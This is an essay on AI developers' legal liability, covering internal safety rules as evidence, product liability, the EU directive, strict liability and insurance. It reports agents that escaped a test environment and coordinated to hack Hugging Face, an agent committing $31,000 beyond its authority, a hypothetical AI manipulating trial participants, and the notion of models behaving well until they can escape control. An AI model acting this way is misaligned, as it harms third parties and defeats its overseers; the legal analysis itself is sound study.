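An Indiana case concerned what a judge may tell jurors about a company rule they have already seen. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart store. The store's manual told staff to clean up spills immediately and never leave one unattended. The judge told the jury that breaking the manual's rules tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury set Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because it found her 30% at fault.

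In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The court accepted that jurors could see the manual, but reasoned that Wal-Mart might have set stricter rules than it thought ordinary care required, for example to make its shops look tidy. Even if the manual did show Wal-Mart's idea of ordinary care, the law uses an objective standard. A company that sincerely thinks it is being careful can still be negligent, so the court considered a company's belief that it should do more equally irrelevant.

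A company's belief that it needs to do more is better evidence than its belief that it does enough. It has an obvious interest in thinking that it does enough, so when it concludes that it needs to do more, at its own expense, it probably has a reason.

### Penalising the careful company

Judges who limit the use of internal rules often quote a warning from the Third Circuit's *Titchnell v. United States* (1982). The federal appeals court said that holding hospitals liable for falling short of their own stricter guidelines would unfairly penalise those "who strive for excellence" and benefit those that aimed no higher than the local norm.

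Defendants quote the warning, but the patient in that case won with the help of the clinic's own rules. Lonnie Titchnell, who was 71 and had already had two strokes, went to a clinic for a swine flu vaccination in 1976. Under county guidelines, staff were supposed to ask patients several questions, but they asked him only whether he was allergic to eggs. He had a severe stroke by the next morning. The court upheld an award of almost $220,000, partly because the guidelines were relevant evidence of standard practice in the county's clinics.

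Lawyers also cite the New York Court of Appeals' *Longacre v. Yonkers Railroad Co* (1923). A young boy had jumped from a moving trolley car, and his lawyers relied on an order telling drivers to keep the front doors closed. The company's lawyer argued that the more carefully an employer regulates its staff, the more often their disobedience will make it liable. The judges thought this "well argued" but did not decide the point. They excluded the order because it was meant to stop passengers from getting in the driver's way, and granted the boy a new trial based on the other evidence.

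In the invented case, the developer in version C would again be better off because it wrote no rules. A survey of such cases on JD Supra quotes a federal court in Washington, D.C., calling this a "perverse incentive" because companies might abandon their rules or rewrite them to require very little.

Two defence lawyers give similar advice in a 2017 article for USLAW, which compares ways of writing a shop's inspection policy. If the policy requires the manager to inspect the floor "regularly", she can honestly testify that she followed it whether she walked the floor two, three or four times that day. If it requires an inspection every three hours and she is late because of lunch, a customer who falls can show the jury that she violated it. The lawyers acknowledge that specific policies give staff structure and discipline, and recommend a balance.

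It is less clear how much companies respond to this incentive. Massachusetts courts have admitted a company's violations of its own rules as evidence of negligence for more than a century, yet employers there, including the nursing home company in *Lev*, have kept writing manuals. Companies need written rules to manage their staff, but they have less need for rules that restrict their own executives, such as a minimum testing period before a launch. The fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to discourage rules that restrict executives, which are the promises outsiders most want AI developers to make.

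### What else a rule can prove

A claimant may use a company's rule to show that the company knew about a danger, rather than to prove how much care the law required. Winters (1959), in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action*, collected cases in which courts allowed this. A rule requiring special precautions in a particular place or situation tends to show such knowledge. In a 1955 Arizona case, a railcar rolling without an engine hit a car at a crossing. The railway's rules required a crew member to go into the crossing first, and the court admitted them to show that the railway realised, or should have realised, that its conduct was unreasonably risky. A claimant can use a rule in this way without showing that the company broke it.

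A rule can also show that a precaution was feasible, since a company presumably thinks its staff can do what it tells them to do. The rule has to describe a particular action. The 21-day rule, for example, shows that the developer thought it could test for three weeks, but not which dangers it knew about. A framework that names biological weapons as a risk shows that the developer knew of the danger, but gives little evidence of what the developer could have done about it.

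Under Winters, a company's rule counted as evidence of feasibility until the company abandoned it or showed that it was impractical. The developer in version D could say that it had abandoned the 21-day rule before the release, but a claimant would reply that the rule could hardly have become impractical in the final week.

These uses can make a company's rule relevant even in New York. In *Slaughter v. The City of New York* (2020), a man staying in temporary housing fell from a top bunk that had no guardrail, became quadriplegic and died within a few months. The New York Appellate Division judges repeated that breaking an unusually strict policy is not evidence of negligence. But they let the claim against the shelter's operator continue because the maintenance director had testified that the staff knew unguarded top bunks were dangerous and fitted guardrails to those that people would sleep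 in.

Justice McGuire, who dissented in Branham's case, wanted to use the cinema's policy to show what its staff actually knew. If an usher checked the aisle every 15 minutes and the boy sat there for eight, the chance that the usher saw him was 8 in 15, or about 53%. The majority called this speculation, because there was no evidence that anyone had made the checks that day. An AI developer's reporting rules could likewise help show what its executives knew. If testers had to tell executives about alarming results within a day, and records show that they did, the executives could hardly deny knowing.

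### Safety work that others rely on

Companies can owe a duty of care when they take on a safety task and other people rely on them to do it. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it ran one and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

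A company's duty comes from the task it takes on, and its own rules can help to show what that task was for. According to JD Supra's survey, a Texas appeal court in 1987 considered a manual that required an insurer's boiler inspectors to tell customers about code violations. The manual was evidence of why the insurer carried out the inspections, but it did not create a duty. Midpage, a legal research service, summarises another Texas case, about drilling mud that could spill from a truck onto a highway. The company argued that its safety policy could not create a duty by itself. The court held that the company might still owe one, because it had undertaken to load the truck and was supposed to check that the load was secure.

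Suppose the developer in version B told a hospital that it tested every model for 21 days, so the hospital skipped its own checks. A patient injured by the model's advice could argue that the developer had taken on part of the hospital's safety work. That argument might succeed even if the judge would not let the jury treat the 21-day rule as evidence of reasonable care. A stranger who had not relied on the developer's statement would have a harder case, as would one who had not relied on an auditor's certificate.

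Relying on a rule can also help a victim who is accused of carelessness. Winters describes a mail clerk who stepped out from behind a stopped train without looking and was killed by another train coming through the station at 25 miles an hour. The railway's rules barred trains from passing a train that was loading or unloading passengers. The court admitted the rule because the clerk had worked there for a year and had probably counted on it. A hospital could similarly argue that it was reasonable to skip its own tests because the developer had promised to do them.

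### When a regulation absorbs a company's rules

A company's rule has much more legal force if a regulation makes breaking the rule a breach of the regulation. For example, 49 CFR 218.99, a federal regulation on trains that an engine pushes from behind, requires each railway to adopt a rule that meets the regulation's requirements. Anyone who breaks that rule also breaks the regulation.

In March 2017 a locomotive struck a railway worker in a New Orleans yard. The railway had adopted some of its rules under a regulation that specifically incorporated them. A federal judge held that if the railway had broken one of these rules and this contributed to the injury, it was negligent without further proof, and the worker's own carelessness would not reduce his damages. This did not apply to the railway's rules on horns and radio frequencies, because no regulation specifically incorporated them.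 Other regulations told railways to file their rules with regulators or made employers responsible for staff compliance, but that was not enough.

California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so it looks more like the regulation that incorporated the company's rules than the ones that did not. The people hurt in version B could therefore argue that the developer broke the law when it broke its published rule. The *Restatement (3d) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, treats an unexcused violation of a statute as negligence if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. California law instead presumes that the violator was careless, but lets the violator rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

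SB 53's narrow purpose would be the first difficulty for claimants. The law covers only catastrophes, so a shooting like the one at Florida State University would be far too small to qualify. Claimants would have a better argument after a major biological weapons attack, for example.

The regulation on pushed trains also sets minimum requirements for the railway's rule, including that someone must make sure the track is clear. SB 53, by contrast, lists topics for a developer's framework but lets the developer decide most of what the framework says about them. A judge might doubt that legislators wanted a developer's optional third week of testing to become a duty to the whole public. The claimant could reply that legislators deliberately made it illegal for a developer to break its framework.

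Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives injured people a general right to sue when a developer violates its own safety framework. They could still sue for negligence and argue that the statute defines reasonable care, but the lack of a statutory right to sue would give judges another reason to be cautious about accepting that argument.

Claimants must also show that the developer owed them a duty. Morrison Mahoney, the law firm on the winning side of a recent construction case, reports that Massachusetts's highest court would not base a new duty on the state building code or federal workplace safety rules. The case appears to be *Luis Contento Suquilanda vs. Skyway Roofing, Inc* (2026). If courts took the same view of AI statutes, a developer's breach of its own safety framework could help show that it was careless, but not that it owed the claimant a duty.

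### Versions B, C and D under each approach

The table assumes that the developer owed the victims a duty and that 21 days is more than reasonable care requires. A jury could find otherwise if the judge leaves the question open.

| Approach | B: broke its 21-day rule | C: had no rule | D: cut its rule to 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The judge excludes the rule as evidence of negligence | The jury considers the 14 days on other evidence | The judge excludes the old rule for the same reason |
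| Texas | The rule cannot establish the standard alone, so the claimant probably needs an expert | The claimant probably needs an expert | The claimant probably needs an expert, and keeping the new rule is no defence |
| Florida and Indiana | The jury may see the rule, but the judge must not present it as the legal standard | The jury considers other evidence | The jury may see a relevant rule, but neither rule sets the standard |
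| Massachusetts | Breaking the rule is some evidence of negligence | There is no broken rule to use | There is no breach, but the old rule may show what the developer had thought necessary |
| A regulation absorbs the rule | Breaking the rule is negligence, unless the developer has an excuse | There is no breach unless the regulation required a testing rule | There is no breach if the change was valid |

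New York law comes closest to treating versions B and C alike. This removes a developer's incentive to avoid writing a rule, but it also keeps evidence from the jury that might help it decide. The two versions are treated most differently when a regulation absorbs the developer's rule. That approach also rewards the developer in version D for changing its rule in time, unless the regulation controls changes.

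In Massachusetts, the developer in version D would have to explain why it changed its rule. The old rule would hardly matter if the developer could produce records showing that the third week of tests had only repeated the first two, but it could be damaging if the only explanation was an email about the launch date.

### Lawsuits that quote a developer's rules

People suing AI developers have already cited changes like the one in version D against them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their amended complaint cites successive versions of the company's rules for its models, including its Model Spec. It alleges that the rules once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI changed them in May 2024 so that the model would stay in the conversation. It also alleges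 that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch a model before Google's. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

The old rule could help the family show that OpenAI knew about the danger and could have made ChatGPT refuse. But it does not prove that refusing was safer. OpenAI could answer that it changed the rule because a person in distress may be worse off if a chatbot abruptly ends the conversation. The allegation about testing is simpler, because a company that cuts planned tests to beat a competitor has no comparable safety reason.

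### Safety analysis as an exhibit

Claimants can use other documents besides published rules. Suppose the safety lead in version B had written, "We found the worst problem in our last model during the third week." That sentence would be much stronger evidence than the 21-day rule, because it shows why the third week mattered. Claimants can often make a company hand over relevant documents before trial, including some that the jury never sees. A company that fears this may encourage staff to raise concerns by phone, which makes it harder for colleagues to check the reasoning or act on it later.

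Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects some safety work that companies do after an injury. If a company takes a measure that would have made the injury less likely, claimants cannot use the measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was. After the harm in version B, a developer that extended its testing to 28 days would normally have this protection.

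The 21-day rule would not be excluded from evidence, because the developer adopted it before the harm. The Massachusetts judges defended this distinction in *Stevens*. A company that adds a safeguard after an accident may have learned something new, so the change does not show that it was careless before. A rule from before the accident shows what the company already thought necessary. That is a good reason to treat the two differently as evidence, but admitting either one could discourage safety work.

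The timing of a safety measure can create difficulties for AI developers, which often change a model after releasing it. Suppose a model helps a user hurt someone in March, the developer adds a filter in April, and a customer still running the old version hurts someone else in May. Rule 407 bars the March victim from using the filter to prove negligence, but it does not bar the May victim from doing so. Many federal courts also hold that the rule covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it.

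Companies have asked courts for a broader "self-critical analysis privilege", which would let them keep candid reviews of their own failures confidential. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death, because doctors might not speak frankly if claimants could read the minutes. Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect the routine safety reviews a shipping company had done before an accident. It thought companies had enough other reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

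That argument is more convincing for ships than for AI. A shipping company that ignores slippery decks will soon have injured passengers and crew, but a developer might ignore a rare danger for years without anyone finding out. Developers can have lawyers direct some of their safety reviews, because a separate privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. But that privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and engineers may learn less from a review written mainly to prepare for a lawsuit.

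Congress dealt with a similar problem in medicine in 2005. It protected certain safety reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but did not protect patients' ordinary medical records. A similar law for AI could protect developers' frank discussions of what went wrong while letting injured people obtain the original test results.

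## Product liability and liability without fault

A company's rules, test records and emails help show how carefully it behaved. In a product liability case, the claimant does not need much of this evidence and can argue that the product itself was defective.

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Most of California's supreme court justices decided the case under negligence law, but Justice Roger Traynor thought the company should pay whether or not it had been careless. He argued that the company was better placed than the waitress to prevent such accidents, and that it could insure against them and spread the cost over all its customers. The court adopted Traynor's rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

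### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. The maker is liable even if it inspected every bottle as well as anyone could. A design defect makes every unit dangerous. A warning defect means the maker failed to give adequate instructions or tell people about a danger.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI, because every copy of a model has the same weights. But a claimant might argue that a model departs from its intended design, and so has a manufacturing defect, whenever it does something its developer trained it not to do. For example, ChatGPT would arguably be defective if it complied with a request it should refuse under OpenAI's published rules. That argument would make developers strictly liable for falling short of their own standards, so a developer with undemanding rules would avoid this liability.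 Courts seem more likely to treat the behaviour as part of the design, since every copy would tend to do the same thing.

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses the product in a foreseeable way. Parents know what they expect of a homework chatbot, so the test suits a case about one that encouraged a child to self-harm, but it is much less suited to a case about a model that helped someone attack a power grid. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court confined the test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience.

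Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer, which is close to applying the Hand formula to the product. California helps claimants by requiring the maker to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978).

Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have sold instead. In principle the jury compares the two products, but the safer version normally counts only if the company could have foreseen the danger and made the change at the time. Experts therefore dispute what the company knew, what it tested and what its competitors were doing, much as they would in a negligence case. In 2015, Florida's supreme court declined to require claimants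 to identify an alternative design, partly because of the burden on injured people.

A claimant who has to propose an alternative design must identify a specific change, such as a filter for questions about nerve agents, and show that it would probably have stopped the user in question without ruining the model for everyone else. Showing that the developer tested too briefly is not enough, because more testing protects people only if the developer changes something as a result.

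California also lets claimants use evidence that courts elsewhere often exclude. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its supreme court let a claimant use a safety improvement made after an accident to help prove a product defect, although state law bars using such evidence to prove negligence. The judges doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the evidence out of one trial. If an AI developer adds a filter after an injury, a claimant in California may therefore be able to use it to show a jury what the alternative design was.

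### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. But the court noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

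In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". For example, Megan Garcia could claim that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component of the app.

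One trial judge made this ruling before hearing any evidence, so other courts need not follow it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

A chatbot app is hard to separate from the expressions in it. An age check is clearly part of the app, but a tendency to flatter distressed users exists only in what the chatbot tells them. If courts treat that tendency as expression, families could sue over little more than age checks and parental controls. Calling it design seems more sensible, because the developer trained the tendency into the product without choosing any particular sentence.

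The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had "exercised all possible care". However, a claimant alleging a defective design would have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Evidence about the developer's conduct would therefore still matter. The bill would also stop developers from waiving users' rights through terms and conditions. A product that violated a safety statute would count as defective, but compliance would not be a complete defence.

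### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn, as well as for negligence. In November 2025 OpenAI responded that his death resulted from his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which prohibited use by people under 18 without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

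In California, misuse normally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of use, so that part of OpenAI's defence looks weak. The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show a safety feature working. The family can reply that a safer design would have ended the conversations or alerted someone.

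Many similar suits followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a mother sued over her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more cases in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

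Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim is closer to the mushroom case than the mental health claims are, because the alleged defect is wrong information. But unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same words, ChatGPT wrote its advice for one person who had described his symptoms.

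People who never used the product can also sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because they cannot inspect a product or choose a safer one. The ruling helps the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the son's paranoid beliefs about her.

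Whether such claims could succeed was still unsettled in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. It also excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may face a similar argument about expression.

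A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and cybersecurity requirements. A company cannot escape liability for a defect that appears later if the defect comes from software updates, or a lack of safety updates, within its control.

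Only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A company whose network an AI agent broke into would have to sue under a different law.

The directive is most useful to claimants who cannot see how a model was built. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

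- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, was likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. A developer's breach of its own rules is not among the listed grounds for a presumption, though it might help make a claim plausible.

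The developer's most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge when the product was under its control. This is much harder to prove than reasonable care, because it depends on the best knowledge available anywhere. The defence would probably fail if the developer could have found the danger with an expensive test, even one that no competitor used. The directive lets countries abolish this defence for particular kinds of product under certain conditions.

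EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the person might be able to sue the government for failing to act.

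### When taking care is not enough

All these rules require a defect, and a claimant may be unable to prove one if nobody knows how to build a safer model. The law has a stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. An activity usually qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

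The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI this way. He points out that courts in negligence cases examine only a narrow range of choices. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court will consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or had a good enough reason for the trip. Similarly, a court might examine how a developer tested a model without considering whether it should have built the model. A developer that has to pay for every harm caused by the activity's dangers has a reason to consider both questions.

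In 2024 Anthropic suggested to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that best practices may be inadequate, because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem. A company could follow them all and still know that users would get around its safeguards. Strict liability would give it a reason to wait until safeguards improved.

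*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows why courts might resist strict liability for AI. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a railway yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner wanted the company that shipped it to pay regardless of fault. The federal appeals court refused because carelessness probably caused the leak, and negligence law could deter carelessness. On this reasoning, strict liability is suitable for AI only if careful developers would still cause serious accidents. Weil thinks they would, since nobody can reliably make powerful models behave as intended. But that explanation fits poorly when the developer skipped a standard test.

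Whether AI meets the requirement that the activity be uncommon is also debatable. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Training seems the better comparison with blasting, which is considered uncommon even though everyone nearby may use roads and buildings that it made possible.

### A harm too large to pay for

Strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose each release of a powerful model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion.

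- Average harm per release: $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion
- Average payment per release: $100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million

A precaution that cost $200 million and halved the risk would save the public an average of $500 million but save the developer and its insurers only $5 million. Liability alone would therefore not give them enough reason to pay for it.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so companies would pay for it before a catastrophe happens. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and also for having released a system that might have deceived people on a much larger scale.

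In the numerical example, the damages awarded after near misses have to make up the missing $990 million per release. How large each award must be depends on how common near misses are.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Chance of a near miss per release | Punitive award needed | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | $99 billion | Only just |
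| 10 | 0.1% | $990 billion | No |

In the top two rows, with awards on this scale, a precaution that halved the chance of both near misses and catastrophes would save the developer about $500 million, so it would be worth buying. In the bottom row, it would save at most $55 million. Weil recognises this limit and suggests that regulators might have to approve models in advance if warning shots are rare.

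Precautions that prevent near misses may not prevent catastrophes. Weil notes that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer that faced a $9.9 billion award after every visible failure would work hard to eliminate visible failures. If it did so by training its models to avoid only the misbehavior that people notice, it would save money while the main danger remained.

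Courts would also have to depart from the usual law of punitive damages, which punishes malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the drug trial's victims suffered $10 million in harm, a punitive award of $9.9 billion would be 990 times their compensation. Legislators could instead create a charge for dangerous near misses, payable to the public. This would also avoid labeling a payment punitive when the company may not deserve punishment.

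### Caps and insurance

Damages for near misses would be very unpredictable. If one jury estimated the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the second would award about a hundredth as much on the same evidence. Weil wants researchers to develop better ways to estimate such risks, but until they do, a developer could hardly plan for the cost.

Strict liability might also keep useful models off the market. Suppose a model would bring the public $3 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm on average, but the developer would earn only $1 billion from it. Releasing it would leave society $1 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion. Weil thinks strict liability would slow developers down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. That holds if developers can collect most of the benefits through their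 prices, which is doubtful for a model that speeds up medical research. Strict rules in one country could also drive developers to another, though Weil notes that courts where the victims live could still hold them liable.

Insurance can replace a rare, enormous bill with regular premiums. But insurers rely on records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI.

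Nuclear power offers a possible model for AI liability. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault, make it the only company that victims can sue, cap its total liability and require it to carry insurance. The United States reaches a similar result in a more complicated way through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on the operators' liability.

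Exclusive liability spares victims from working out which of many companies was responsible. For AI, victims could sue the developer without having to sue the firms that supplied its chips or built an app on its model. A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure, but Weil objects that caps suit systems meant mainly to compensate people, whereas AI developers need a reason to prevent losses above the cap.

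Removing a cap on liability may not help much if the company cannot pay. Japan made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but the 2011 accident cost far more than the company could afford, and the government had to rescue it.

Insurers might help prevent accidents as well as pay for them. They can inspect a developer, charge it more for risky practices or refuse to cover it. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes increased harm by underpricing risks to win customers, or by encouraging customers to treat safety checks as a formality and hide information.

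Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects the greatest benefit from insurance against catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, because customers already have some reason to avoid products that endanger themselves. He recommends requiring the major developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through a single specialist insurer that they own jointly. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial interest in the others' safety. The insurer might, for example, require 21 days of testing from all its members, so that no developer lost customers by being the only one to wait. But the members would share an interest in keeping premiums low, so outsiders would need to check that the insurer was not lenient.

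### Congress and AI agents

Product liability would be little help to the victim of the break-in at Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, summarises METR's findings that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 carried out the attack. The agents had escaped from a test environment, so OpenAI had arguably not sold or supplied the product that did the damage. In addition, the harm was to a company's computer systems rather than to a person.

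On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to hold companies responsible for recklessly making AI agents. Other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. The law professor Paul Ohm told the subcommittee that prosecutors might struggle to apply hacking laws, which often require proof of human intent. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury.

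Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy chose a different standard for their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main federal hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the precautions were reasonable, as in a negligence suit, but executives could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for failing to meet a standard on which experts disagree.

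It can be fair to hold a company strictly liable for a break-in by its AI agent, even if it took every known precaution, because somebody has to bear the cost and the company ran the agent. Criminal punishment, such as sending an executive to prison, requires much stronger evidence of personal fault.

California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law does not settle how to divide the cost between a developer and a user. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. Yao argues that courts should use the agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorised.

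Other proposals were more limited or less complete. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

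None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. News reports conflict on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill or only announced it. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, were preparing new legislation that would include company liability. President Trump has urged Congress to hold back on regulation and could veto such legislation.

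### Version A and the debt without blame

In November 1905 a storm struck Duluth, Minnesota, while the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing ropes as they wore through, and the ship battered the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, since the ship might have been lost if they had cast off. But the shipowner had to pay $500 for the damage, because it had saved its own property at the dock owner's expense.

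The developer in version A of the invented case is in a somewhat similar position. It kept its rule and tested for 21 days, more than twice as long as its peers, and nobody has shown that it was careless. But it released the model for its own benefit, and a stranger suffered the loss. Requiring it to pay need not imply criticism. The developer could even agree that it should pay, just as the lorry driver who was not at fault might want to help the child's family.

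Whether the law would make it pay depends on the type of claim and on how courts treat the user's part in the harm.

| Type of claim | Do the 21 days of testing help the developer? | Could the user's misuse defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, as evidence of reasonable care | Yes, especially if it was unforeseeable |
| Design defect in the United States | A little, as evidence that it could not have foreseen the danger | Yes, if it was unforeseeable or no reasonable design would have prevented it |
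| EU directive | Only if they help to show that nobody could have discovered the defect | Not by itself, if a defect also helped to cause the harm |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | No | Perhaps, because courts disagree about deliberate crimes |

A product is not defective just because a criminal uses it. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a mass shooting on a New York commuter train sued the maker of the bullets, which expanded on impact to cause worse wounds. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the bullets had worked as intended. The developer in version A could likewise argue that its model answered questions accurately, as intended, and that the user chose to do harm.

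Weil sees a difference between guns and AI that weakens this argument. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers already build safeguards that try to block harmful uses and allow harmless ones. If a better filter would have stopped the user and left the model just as useful to others, the victims can reasonably call its absence a defect. The claim would probably fail if the user assembled the plan from many innocent-looking questions, because there may have been no practical filter that could stop it.

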